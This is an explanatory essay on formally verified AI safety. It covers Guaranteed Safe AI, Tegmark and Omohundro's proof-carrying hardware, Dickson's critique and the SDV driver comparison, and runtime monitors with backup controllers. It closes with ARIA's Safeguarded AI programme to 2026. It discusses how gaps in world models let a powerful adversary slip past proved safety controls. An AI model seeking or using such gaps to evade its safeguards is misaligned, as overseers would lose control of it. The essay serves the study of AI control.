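Some researchers want proofs about an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification within the model. The braking shield is a small example whose world model is a fixed braking rate and a stationary object. The paper's own examples include household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate.

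They would accept a limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty. For example, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the car makes two decisions a second, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 99.3% for one hour of driving but only 49% for 100 hours. Someone also has to justify the one-in-a-million figure, presumably with measurements from real roads.

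In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claimed that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They want hardware that runs only software that carries a proof that it meets a specification. Finding a proof may take a powerful AI system, but a program of about 300 lines can check one. They expect neural networks to discover useful algorithms and other tools to turn these into ordinary code with proofs, so most of the deployed software would not consist of neural networks.

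Their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may find it. But this follows only if the axioms describe the real system exactly. A property that holds in the real system can lack a proof because the model allows behavior the system doesn't, as happened when SDV's stub could return any integer. A proof based on a wrong model also doesn't protect the real system.

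### The case against guarantees about the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replied that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody has exact enough models of the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to check for bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they did not verify the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

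Biology is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues want a system that can verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would mean simulating the roughly 36 trillion cells of a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared the request to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomed verified software tools but didn't consider them a substitute for work on AI safety.

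A reader's reply to Dickson's post objected that some of the proposals are much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. The synthesiser could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers could prove that the comparison works. As with a driver rule, experts would write down a known danger and a program would look for it. This wouldn't stop someone from making a new pathogen that isn't on the list.

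Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Windows certification has a simpler version of this problem, because the CodeQL log is only weakly linked to the compiled driver. Checking a physical device for hidden changes would be much harder.

To the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues replied that a model can include its own uncertainty. They added that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. They also argued that an AI system that could carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. This last argument is weak, because carrying out a plan requires predicting only the events that matter to its success, whereas a guarantee must cover everything that might go wrong.

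For human behaviour, they suggest modelling a set of possible actions and having the verifier check them all. SDV's environment model did the same for kernel calls that could succeed or fail. On a city street, however, this approach may rule out normal driving. A car at 20 m/s takes four seconds to stop, and in that time a pedestrian can walk six metres. If the model allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, the shield must slow the car whenever someone stands near the kerb ahead. If the model excludes this, the proof doesn't cover pedestrians who do step out.

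Seshia and colleagues chose device drivers as an example of a system with a well-defined interface to its surroundings, and rush-hour traffic as the opposite. The table compares the five obstacles they list with what Microsoft's engineers faced.

| Obstacle | Windows drivers | Learned systems |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the surroundings | Engineers wrote stubs for documented kernel functions | Nobody can list everything in traffic that matters |
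| Writing the specification | Rules about the order of calls | No agreed definition of recognising a person |
| Modelling the system | The source code is available and fixed | Further training can change the network |
| Computing the answer | Most checks finished within 20 minutes | Checks may involve continuous motion and probabilities |
| Designing for correctness | Microsoft designed WDF alongside its rules | Engineers would have to choose training data and network designs that ensure the property |

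Microsoft's engineers spent years writing and correcting their first SDV rules, even with a documented interface and kernel experts to consult. This supports Dickson's doubts about models of bodies and cities. SDV still found hundreds of real bugs, which shows that an imperfect model can be useful for bug-finding. But Tegmark and Omohundro need a model with no gaps that an adversary could exploit.

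Supporters hope that AI systems will write the world models. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but sees little evidence that it can supply the missing science. A proof checker rejects wrong proofs, but people can find errors in a world model only by observing the world, and they may find them too late.

Seshia and colleagues suggest that a system monitor its own assumptions while it runs. Dalrymple and colleagues add a backup controller that relies on weaker assumptions and takes over when a monitor finds a problem. This works if the warning comes early enough, as when a car measures its grip during gentle braking and lowers its speed before an emergency. If the car first detects ice during an emergency stop, the warning comes too late.

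### What the projects had demonstrated by 2026

The largest test of these ideas in the sources is a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), initially led by Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show AI systems working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the programme had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI models because general models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. ARIA later cancelled the planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main application, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

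In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that £18 million moved from training models to building verification tools. She also considers timely international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI less likely than before. None of these reasons implies that the physical world is impossible to model. Still, the change means that the programme's first major tests will be in software, where Dickson also expects formal verification to be useful.

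Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. This has a good precedent. In an earlier American programme that used real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers. The team on one of ARIA's projects on physical operations has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. The team is still working with companies to build and test AI tools, and ARIA's page reports no guarantee for a working supply chain.

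Demonstrations involving learned algorithms are much smaller. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described extracting an addition algorithm from a trained network as Python code and proving in Dafny that it adds all numbers correctly. He called it a toy example, and addition has an exact specification, which few everyday tasks have. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn world models in a form that tools can analyse. It cites earlier work on measuring the error in learned models but presents the complete system as a vision for future research.
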